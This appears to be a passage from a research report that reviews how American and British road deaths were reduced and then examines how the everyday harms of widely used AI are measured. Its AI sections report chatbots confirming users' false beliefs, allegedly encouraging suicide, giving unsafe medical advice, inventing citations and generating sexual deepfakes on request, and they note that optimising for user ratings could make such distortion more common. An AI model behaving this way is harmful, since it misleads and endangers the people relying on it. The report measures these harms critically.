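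### Nader and the 1966 act

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this research to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Carmakers and official campaigns had long blamed road deaths on bad driving. Nader replied that people would always make mistakes, and that manufacturers knew how to make those mistakes less deadly but preferred to spend money on styling. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for sudden losses of control. A federal investigation in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but his wider argument did not depend on the Corvair.

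General Motors hired detectives to look into Ralph Nader's private life, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Later that year Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The act created an agency, which became NHTSA in 1970, with the power to set minimum safety standards for every new vehicle. Congress expected the agency to require features that manufacturers would not otherwise develop, and treated cost as secondary. It added the power to order recalls of defective vehicles almost as an afterthought.

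People who blamed drivers were largely right about what causes crashes. Mashaw and Harfst cite a 2008 survey for Congress that attributed about 95 percent of accidents to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4 percent to vehicle failure. But addressing the cause of crashes is not necessarily the best way to prevent deaths, since a padded dashboard protects drivers even in collisions caused by their own mistakes.

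### From standards to recalls

The agency did not remain the kind of regulator Congress designed. Mashaw and Harfst, who also argued this in their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, blame American legal culture, which they think tolerates punishment after the event much better than general rules before it. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges then asked for real-world evidence that the technology was practicable, which the agency could hardly supply for technology not yet in wide use. The agency lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including those on antilock brakes and automatic protection such as air bags.

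The court threw out most of the rule on automatic protection but left in place one option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Carmakers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models, and motorists were furious. Safety campaigners estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

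The same 1974 law strengthened recalls by requiring manufacturers to repair defects free of charge. Judges also treated recalls much more favorably than rules. The agency had to show only that a safety-related part was failing in more than trivial numbers, not that anyone had been hurt. By the mid-1980s, the agency had largely stopped writing major new standards. When it resumed around 2000, it mostly required features that manufacturers were already fitting. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared on American cars in 1998. About half of new cars had it by 2010, while the federal requirement was still taking effect.

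Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed this history in Senate testimony in 2013. He argued that the agency had kept issuing a substantial body of rules and that courts had not struck down an unusual number. But by his count, the agency published an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976 and 19 a year over the next decade, which partly supports Mashaw and Harfst. A count of documents is also a poor measure of what they required. Manufacturers had little reason to sue over the later rules, so courts had few occasions to overturn them.

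Recalls grew from about 162 million vehicles and items of equipment between 1966 and 1985 to 641 million in the following thirty years. Yet McDonald (2009) concluded in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that nobody knew whether the safety benefits justified the cost, and Mashaw and Harfst found no solid evidence that they did. They cite one statistical model in which recalling a type of car cuts its accidents by about 10 percent. That is plausible for a badly defective type, but it can't hold for cars in general if vehicle failure causes only 2.4 percent of accidents. Recalling an air bag that might explode is sensible, but recalls can have played only a small part in the overall decline in road deaths.

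### Data, alcohol, belts and ambulances

In 1975 NHTSA began a national census of fatal crashes, now called the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. It records details such as the vehicle, the seating position and whether the person killed wore a belt. Researchers can use it to compare deaths in cars built just before and just after a design change. The agency had published 82 such evaluations by June 2014.

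After a drunk driver killed her daughter, Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, and campaigns against drink-driving grew stronger. States tightened their laws, and from 1984 Congress pressed them to raise the drinking age to 21. These measures lower the crash rate by preventing some of the most dangerous trips. Alcohol-related road deaths were 33 percent lower in 2002 than in 1982, while other road deaths rose by 43 percent, according to *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving*. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* reports that alcohol-related deaths among people aged 15 to 20 fell by 59 percent between 1982 and 1995.

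Both groups of crashes involved the same roads and kinds of car, so the contrast between them is good evidence that less drunk driving saved lives. The contrast somewhat exaggerates the effect, because when a driver who would have crashed even when sober doesn't drink, the crash moves from one group to the other.

Federal standards required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them. In 1984 the government announced that it would require air bags or automatic belts unless states with two thirds of the population made wearing seat belts compulsory. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws. New York passed the first one that year, and 49 states had such laws by the mid-1990s.

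Belt laws still depend on enforcement. Pressley, Puri and He (2023) report in *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York* that more than 90 percent of people in front seats in New York State wear belts by day, but nearly half of the vehicle occupants who die are unbelted. In the crashes they studied, mortality was 32.9 percent during and just after the yearly enforcement campaign, 40.9 percent before it and 37.1 percent later.

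Emergency medicine limits the harm after a crash. In 1966 the National Academy of Sciences reported that undertakers ran about half of the country's ambulance services, largely because a hearse could carry a person lying down. A second act of Congress that year pushed states to set standards for ambulances and their crews. Paramedics and trauma centres followed over the next two decades.

### How many lives did safer vehicles save?

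The most detailed estimate comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), in which NHTSA's own evaluator, Charles Kahane, works backwards from the people who died. NHTSA's evaluations found that an energy-absorbing steering column cuts driver deaths in head-on crashes by 12.1 percent, so if 1,000 drivers would die in cars with 1960 technology, 879 would die with the new column. Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remainder by 42 percent, to 510, and air bags cut that by 25.3 percent, to 381. Kahane therefore infers that for every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in modern cars, the three devices saved another 619.

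He applied this reasoning to every fatal case in the national database from 1975 to 2012 and extended it back to 1960. This gave a total of 613,501 lives saved, with the annual figure rising from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts saved 329,715 of those lives (54 percent), energy-absorbing steering columns 79,989, front air bags 42,856, and better door locks 42,135. The largest jump came with the belt laws, from 4,835 lives saved in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, although most of the belts had been in the cars for years.

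The total does not depend on the order in which Kahane removes the devices, but each device's share does. In the example above, belts get credit for 369 of the 619 lives. They would get 420 if they came first and 276 if they came last, assuming that each device always prevents the same percentage of deaths. NHTSA's official figure for lives saved directly by belts in 2012 is 12,174, while Kahane's is 15,485. He also removes every other safety device, which leaves more potential deaths for belts to prevent.

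Kahane calls the total hypothetical because it assumes that Americans would have driven just as much and in the same way without these technologies. If deaths had kept climbing, he writes, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed home on weekend nights. Those responses would have prevented some of the 613,501 deaths.

The estimates also show when safer vehicles mattered. The figures below cover occupants of cars and light trucks.

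| Year | Actual deaths | Estimated deaths without the technologies | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 28,298 | 0.4% |
| 1969 | 42,117 | 43,273 | 2.7% |
| 1972 | 40,103 | 42,281 | 5.2% |
| 1983 | 29,209 | 33,384 | 12.5% |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 45,461 | 24.7% |
| 2005 | 31,539 | 61,408 | 48.6% |
| 2012 | 21,696 | 49,214 | 55.9% |

Deaths would have fallen sharply in the 1970s even without safer vehicles. Kahane attributes this to the large postwar generation growing out of its most dangerous driving years, the opening of many Interstates, more women driving to work and driving safely, and then an energy crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. But he estimates that, without safer vehicles, occupant deaths would have passed their old peak by 1988 and been over 40 percent above it by 2005. Safer vehicles and belt laws probably did a great deal to prevent this second,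 higher peak, though they did little to start the decline.

### How much of the fall would have happened anyway?

Mashaw and Harfst read Kahane's figures much less favorably, concluding that nearly three quarters of the fall in occupant death rates would have happened without the safety technologies, though the figures they quote give 71 percent. Occupant deaths per 100 million miles fell from 4.57 in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012, and would still have fallen from 4.61 to 1.96 without the technologies.

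The subtraction is correct, but one can equally run it the other way. Suppose that only the vehicle technologies had changed and that roads, drivers and medicine had stayed as they were in 1966. The rate in 2012 would then have been

$$4.61 \times \frac{0.82}{1.96} \approx 1.93,$$

which is also about 70 percent of the actual fall. The two shares add up to 140 percent because the causes multiply: a belt saves fewer lives when there are fewer crashes. Kahane avoids the problem by giving separate percentages. Between 1960 and 2012, vehicle technologies cut the death rate by 56 percent and everything else cut it by 57 percent, which together make a fall of 81 percent. On this evidence the two sets of causes were about equally important.

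It is harder to say how much of the vehicle half is due to the 1966 act. Mashaw and Harfst examined 18 technologies that an earlier version of Kahane's study linked to federal standards for cars. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect. Some manufacturers may have acted because they expected a rule. Even so, NHTSA's standards seem to have worked mainly by bringing existing protections to every buyer, including those who bought cheap cars.

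Deaths per mile had also been falling for decades before the federal government regulated car design. In the federal series, they fell by 80 percent in the 40 years from 1921 to 1961, and by 80 percent again in the 48 years from 1966 to 2014. Licensing, traffic codes, better roads and growing experience could all have contributed to the earlier fall. So could hydraulic brakes, safety glass and enclosed metal bodies, which manufacturers adopted without a federal mandate and which Kahane leaves out because NHTSA has never evaluated them.

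The earlier fall in the death rate is strong evidence that a harm rate can fall without a national regulator, but it does not prove that the regulator was useless. The easiest improvements may have come first, and the death rate had stopped falling by the time Congress acted. The earlier improvement also did not reduce total deaths, because driving grew faster than the rate fell.

Kopits and Cropper seem to give safer vehicles less of the credit. In their summary, they attribute most of the decline in occupant deaths per kilometre to less alcohol abuse, better medical services and fewer young drivers. Their detailed estimates support this less strongly, although they attribute nearly 30 percent of the decline to fewer young drivers. Using deaths from liver cirrhosis as a stand-in for alcohol abuse, they estimate an effect of less than 6 percent in most countries. A 10 percent rise in doctors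 per person, their stand-in for emergency care, is associated with about 3 percent fewer occupant deaths, and this estimate is only marginally significant.

The unexplained fall of about 4 percent a year matters much more. It compounds to about 70 percent from 1970 to 1999, and the actual fall over that period averaged 76 percent. Kopits and Cropper left out seat-belt use because too few countries had figures for it, so the unexplained fall probably includes the effect of belts and belt laws. Their results are therefore compatible with Kahane's large estimate for belts.

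Pedestrian deaths per kilometre showed a similar unexplained fall of about 5 percent a year. Lower alcohol abuse accounted for less than 10 percent of the decline, and having more doctors made no clear difference. Ageing populations and the growth of cities pushed the rate up. Neither study shows how much a particular ambulance service or police campaign contributed. NHTSA has a set of effectiveness estimates for vehicles but no comparable set for roads and driver behaviour.

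### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new federal standards, which required features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems, had saved no lives overall (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). His most confident finding was that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, and that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

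Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the reasoning as a driver's choice of speed $s$. Let $a$ be 1 if the car has an air bag and 0 if it doesn't. The driver maximises

$$E(U) = Y + V(s) - P(a,s)\,L(a,s) - p_a a,$$

where $Y$ is income, $V(s)$ the value of driving faster, $P$ the chance of an accident that causes injury, $L$ the cost of that injury and $p_a$ the price of the air bag. A driver speeds up until the time saved is no longer worth the added danger. An air bag makes speed less dangerous for the driver, so going faster can become worthwhile. The driver may end up safer than before, equally safe or even less safe, and the theory can't say which. A pedestrian gets no protection from the air bag and simply faces a faster car.

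If drivers behave this way, Kahane's total is too high. His method counts a belted driver who survives a bad crash as a life saved, even if, without the belt, that driver would have gone more slowly and avoided the crash.

Later researchers mostly found some compensation but disagreed about its size. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. By contrast, Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle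 up or slow down?*, found enough compensation to weaken the effect of regulation, though they could not measure it precisely.

All of these studies could be biased because careful people may be the first to buy safer cars. To address this, Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, 271 of whom switched to a car with an air bag. After accounting for which drivers chose safer cars, they found no significant effect of air bags or antilock brakes on accidents or injuries, and inferred that drivers had given up the added protection in exchange for faster trips. But their original sample contained only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse. With so few, the study could easily have missed a real reduction in serious injuries, so it is weak evidence that air bags don't save lives.

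The record since 1975 is evidence against a complete offset. Between 1970 and 1999, as cars became much safer for their occupants, American deaths among pedestrians and cyclists fell by 41 percent, according to Kopits and Cropper. Less walking explains some of that fall, but under Peltzman's theory these deaths should have risen. A simpler explanation for his original result is that he studied the first few years of the standards, when most cars on the road had been built before the rules took effect. Kahane estimates that the new technologies prevented only about 5 percent of occupant deaths in 1972, an effect that is easy to miss in national statistics.

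### Britain's different mix

British governments relied more on rules about speed and alcohol. The early rules failed because hardly anyone obeyed them. Parliament abolished the national speed limit in 1930, after the transport minister said that no member of the House of Lords observed it. Four years later, Parliament responded to pedestrian deaths by bringing back a limit, set at 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, as Our World in Data recounts.

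Drink-driving law had a similar weakness until 1967. It was already illegal to drive while too drunk to control a car, but police found that hard to prove in court. That year, a new law set a measurable limit for alcohol in the blood, and police received breathalysers to help enforce it. Yearly deaths in drink-driving crashes have since fallen by 82 percent, from 1,640 to about 300. Attitudes also changed after decades of advertising and police tests. Surveys from the late 1970s suggest that over half of male drivers were drinking and driving every week, whereas more than 90 percent of Britons now call drink-driving unacceptable.

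Engineers changed the roads as well. From 1966 drivers had to give way to traffic already on a roundabout, which made roundabouts a better replacement for crossroads. Cars on a roundabout move slowly and rarely meet head-on. A review of 44 studies from various countries found that converting a junction to a roundabout cut fatal accidents by about two thirds.

British road deaths peaked in 1966, long before wearing front seat belts became compulsory in 1983 and European crash-test ratings began in the late 1990s. As in the United States, occupant protection came too late to explain why deaths began to fall, but it helps to explain why they kept falling. Deaths among drivers and passengers fell especially fast in the 1990s and early 2000s.

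Britain also did more to protect people outside cars. In the late 1990s, councils began to introduce 20 mph zones around schools. In a study of 40 European cities, such limits reduced deaths by 37 percent. Pedestrian deaths in Britain have fallen from about 1,600 a year in 1990 to 400, and child deaths from over 600 in 1980 to fewer than 50 in 2021.

### Why did the United States fall behind?

American road deaths were falling more slowly than those of other rich countries well before they rose after 2014. Between 1970 and 1999, deaths per kilometre fell by 68 percent in the United States, the smallest fall among the countries for which Kopits and Cropper had figures for the whole period. They fell by 87 percent in Germany and 86 percent in Japan. Part of the difference arose because American roads were comparatively safe to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

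The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* (2025) that road deaths per person rose by 22.5 percent in the United States between 2013 and 2022, but fell by a median of 19.4 percent in 27 other high-income countries. Pedestrian deaths per person rose by 50 percent in the United States and fell by a median of 24.7 percent in the other countries. By 2019, American men aged 25 to 44 were about 3.5 times as likely to die in transport accidents as men of the same age in comparable countries, according to *US exceptionalism?*.

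The United States still had all its main safety institutions, including federal standards, crash ratings, belt laws and an active plaintiffs' bar. Manufacturers recalled nearly 100 million vehicles in 2014 and 2015. By Kahane's measure, the average vehicle on the road had become safer for its occupants every year up to 2012. But of the 613,501 saved lives in his total, only 2,936 belonged to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, less than half of one percent. Vehicle regulation had done very little for people outside the car, and pedestrian deaths have since risen faster than those of any other group.

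The comparison can't isolate a single missing policy, because the other 27 countries differ in how people travel as well as in their laws. It does show that a country can't build its safety institutions once and rely on them to keep deaths falling. The federal health agency recommends safer road design and lower speeds as well as safer vehicles. Safer road design and lower speeds reduce both the harm rate and severity, and they protect pedestrians even before people replace their cars.

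## What harm is widely used AI doing now, and how well is it counted?

American researchers can look up every fatal road crash since 1975 in one national census, but there is no equivalent for AI. Evidence about its everyday harms comes from company disclosures, experiments, court decisions, surveys and news reports, and some of these support much firmer conclusions than others.

A count of bad events also says little about what AI has added. Swindlers emptied bank accounts and doctors missed diagnoses long before chatbots existed, so part of the harm that occurs while people use AI would have occurred anyway. Let $r_{\text{AI}}$ be the harm rate when people do something with AI's help, and $r_0$ the rate when they do the same thing without it. If the events are equally severe in both cases, then

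$$\text{added harm} = \text{exposure} \times (r_{\text{AI}} - r_0) \times \text{average severity}.$$

The result is negative if AI prevents more harm than it causes. Very few studies measure both rates.

### Chatbots and people in mental distress

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of its ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The categories overlap, and the company expects the numbers to change as its methods improve.

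OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated model behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for its predecessor. The company had chosen these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts disagree about what a bad reply is.

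In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of actual damage in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude itself to classify the conversations, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 0.076 percent of the conversations, the chatbot did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming that government agents were following the user. In 0.048 percent, the text suggested that the user had come to believe something false and had, for instance, acted on it. The researchers regard the second figure as a lower bound because people who later regret acting on bad advice rarely return to the chat to say so.

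About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to win high ratings could make this harm more common without noticing.

Heavy use may also do harm. A study by the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had not told anyone to use it heavily, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers proposed nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and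 poorly designed, and the company did not act on the idea for months.

Evidence about deaths comes mainly from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These complaints can quote the conversations at length, and most harms leave no such detailed record, but they give only one side's account. OpenAI replied to the Raines that ChatGPT had urged their son more than 100 times to seek help.

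In other cases a chatbot is part of the story, but there is no evidence that it helped cause the harm. OpenAI staff debated whether to warn Canadian police about a user's violent conversations months before a school shooting in February 2026 that killed eight people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company may have missed a chance to prevent the attack, but that doesn't show that the chatbot made the attack more likely.

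Chatbots also help some people. In a randomised trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by about half over four weeks among users of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and by much less among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Nobody does that for the hundreds of millions of people who use general chatbots, so the trial is better evidence of what chatbots can do than of what usually happens.

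### From a weekly percentage to a headcount

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its percentages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did the obvious multiplication:

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000.$$

About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and by the same method 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are useful for deciding how many crisis counsellors the company should consult, but they are not counts of injuries.

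To begin with, the detector makes mistakes. OpenAI itself compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a share $p$ of users is really at risk, and the detector catches a fraction $s$ of them but wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of everybody else, the share it flags is

$$sp + f(1-p).$$

If 0.05 percent of users are at risk, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand others, it would flag 0.145 percent of users, close to the published figure. Of the 1.16 million people flagged, about 800,000 would be false alarms. If the published figure instead came from a detector that raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI's post doesn't give the error rates needed to work out the true number.

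Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would also not give the number of people affected in a year. Someone who is suicidal in March may well be suicidal in April, and the company has not disclosed how many of the people it flags each week are new.

The main limitation of the headcount is that it describes the state people were in when they talked to the chatbot, not the chatbot's effect on them. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide every year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would probably have mentioned their distress to it. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 2 percent, the difference would be more than 1,400 deaths a year, but neither the lawsuits nor the disclosed percentages could reveal it.

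### Medical advice

A randomized experiment has tested how people use chatbots for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as the sudden onset of a terrible headache, and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right place to seek care in each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

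The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full scenarios directly, but in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations with members of the public. The users then named one in their final answers less than 34.5 percent of the time. Much of the loss therefore occurred in the exchange between users and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts. Chatbots typically offered about two possibilities without making clear which mattered. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

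The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded somewhat less than half the time. All groups did about equally badly at choosing where to seek care, with 43 percent of answers correct. So in this experiment $r_{\text{AI}}$ was higher than $r_0$ for naming conditions and about the same for choosing where to seek care.

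Those chatbots date from 2024, and current models are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that this alone will help users, since in several scenarios a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent. The participants were also imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might ask more carefully or panic.

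In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors rated 888 replies from four chatbots to 222 questions that patients might ask. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 5 percent for Claude to 13 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Even the lower figure is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million fault rate of the hypothetical assistant described earlier. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's count, but the study can't show how many of them get unsafe advice because its questions were not a sample of what people really ask. Unsafe advice also doesn't always cause harm, since many people ignore it or check it with a pharmacist. No one has followed a large group of ordinary users to see how many came to harm.

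The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026 after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the allegation is true, her death is much closer to harm caused by AI than a death that followed a conversation about something else, though a court would still have to ask whether she would have stopped the medicine anyway.

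Results are more reassuring when a health professional, rather than the patient, uses the model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, worked with or without an AI assistant. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of 4,654 in the group without it. Reviewers found no sign that the assistant had hurt anyone. After adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from a 45 percent fall in the odds of failure to an 8 percent rise, so the trial rules out a large increase in harm but leaves the benefit uncertain.

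In a cardiology trial with a similar lesson, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of an AI system's responses, but they usually caught them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports fewer errors overall when cardiologists worked with the system. Doctors also make mistakes when working alone. A well-known 2014 estimate is that about 5 percent of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. For someone who can't afford a doctor, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or a relative.

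### False citations in science and the courts

Invented references are unusually easy to study because a reference either exists or it doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases of published work. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as odd formatting or an obscure journal. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated that share as the human and clerical baseline, $r_0$, and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated.

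By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21 percent of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on the preprint server arXiv, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. If the trend lasted to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 false references in 2025. Most appeared a few at a time in papers that otherwise looked normal. Checks before publication caught few of them, and 85 percent of those in bioRxiv preprints were still in the journal version.

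Estimates of how common fabricated references are depend heavily on the method. A study in the Lancet by Topaz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers in 2025, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Affected papers had about 1.4 false references each. PubMed Central papers in the sample of Zhao and colleagues have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27 percent means roughly one false reference for every seven papers, more than 40 times the Lancet rate. The rates probably differ because the Lancet team counted only references it could individually identify as fabricated, while the figure from Zhao and colleagues is a statistical surplus that includes every title nobody could find. Both studies found a steep rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also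 found one. Half of the nearly 300 papers it found with invented references at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 came from the latest meeting.

Most false references probably waste a reader's time, and some give undeserved credit to scientists who are already famous. Papers with invented references came disproportionately from less experienced researchers, whose output had risen sharply, and some of that extra research may be valuable.

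Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material since 2025. It held 712 decisions at the end of that year, about 90 percent of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 by November 2026, but that new cases had fallen from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

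The fall may be smaller than it looks. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, about 230 of the additions must be older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the most recent quarters will presumably rise as he finds more. He also relies partly on referrals. He gave four or five interviews a week during the database's first six months and now gives fewer, so fewer people may hear about it and send him cases.

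Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, found the same in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), where 64 of 100 British entries concern people representing themselves and 18 concern lawyers. Lee warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. For many people without a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no help, so some of them are probably better off using one despite the errors.

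Professionals have fewer excuses when their use of AI goes wrong. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 after a report it wrote for the Australian government turned out to contain invented references. In an English assault case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with the victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Copilot did as asked, so the fault lay with the officer, but a count of "AI cases" groups this episode with those in which a chatbot invented a precedent.

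The legal databases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI's help. American state courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which tools built for legal research were wrong between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The databases contain only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. A subtle misreading of a real precedent is less likely to be noticed than an invented case, and it may do the client more harm.

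### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Criminals use AI to write convincing messages, clone voices and fake video. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the apparent chief financial officer, were fake. Newspapers report losses that large, but the typical case is probably a pensioner who hears what sounds like a grandchild asking for money.

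In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. These made up about 2 percent of the roughly one million complaints it received and 4 percent of the some $21 billion in total losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether a machine wrote the message, or somewhat lower, if people blame AI for fraud that humans committed without it. The figures also don't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. Banks and governments use AI against fraud too. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year.

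Sexual deepfakes, realistic sexual images that software makes from ordinary photographs, have fewer benefits to weigh against the harm they do. UNICEF estimated in 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual images in the previous year. Such surveys reach victims who never told the police or a newspaper, but the figure is probably too low because children may not know what happened or may be unwilling to say so.

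In one case, researchers could count the images directly. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, which counted only sexualised images of women, put the figure at 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days.

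These are real rates, about 65 and 41 percent of images, because both the harm and the exposure were public. They don't directly measure abuse, because the campaign group included people in swimwear and neither count could establish how many of the people depicted had consented. Skilled users of photo-editing software could make such pictures decades ago, but few schoolchildren could. AI has mostly raised exposure here, by making the images easy and nearly free to produce. Outsiders can't count the images made on private apps that do the same thing.

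### Automated decisions

Some of the worst documented harm from automation involved no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. The software divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, somebody might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights they then spent on benefits. The software attributed A$1,000 to every fortnight, and so calculated that the person had A$13,000 of unreported income. The government then left it to the person to prove otherwise.

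The automated Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Officials had used income averaging before, and the calculation would have been just as wrong if a clerk had done it. But human checking had limited them to about 20,000 interventions a year, while the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. People were therefore exposed at roughly 50 times the earlier rate, with a worse error rate, and the errors were correlated because every letter came from the same rule. A more sophisticated model could repeat this failure if an agency used it to remove the human checks that limit volume.

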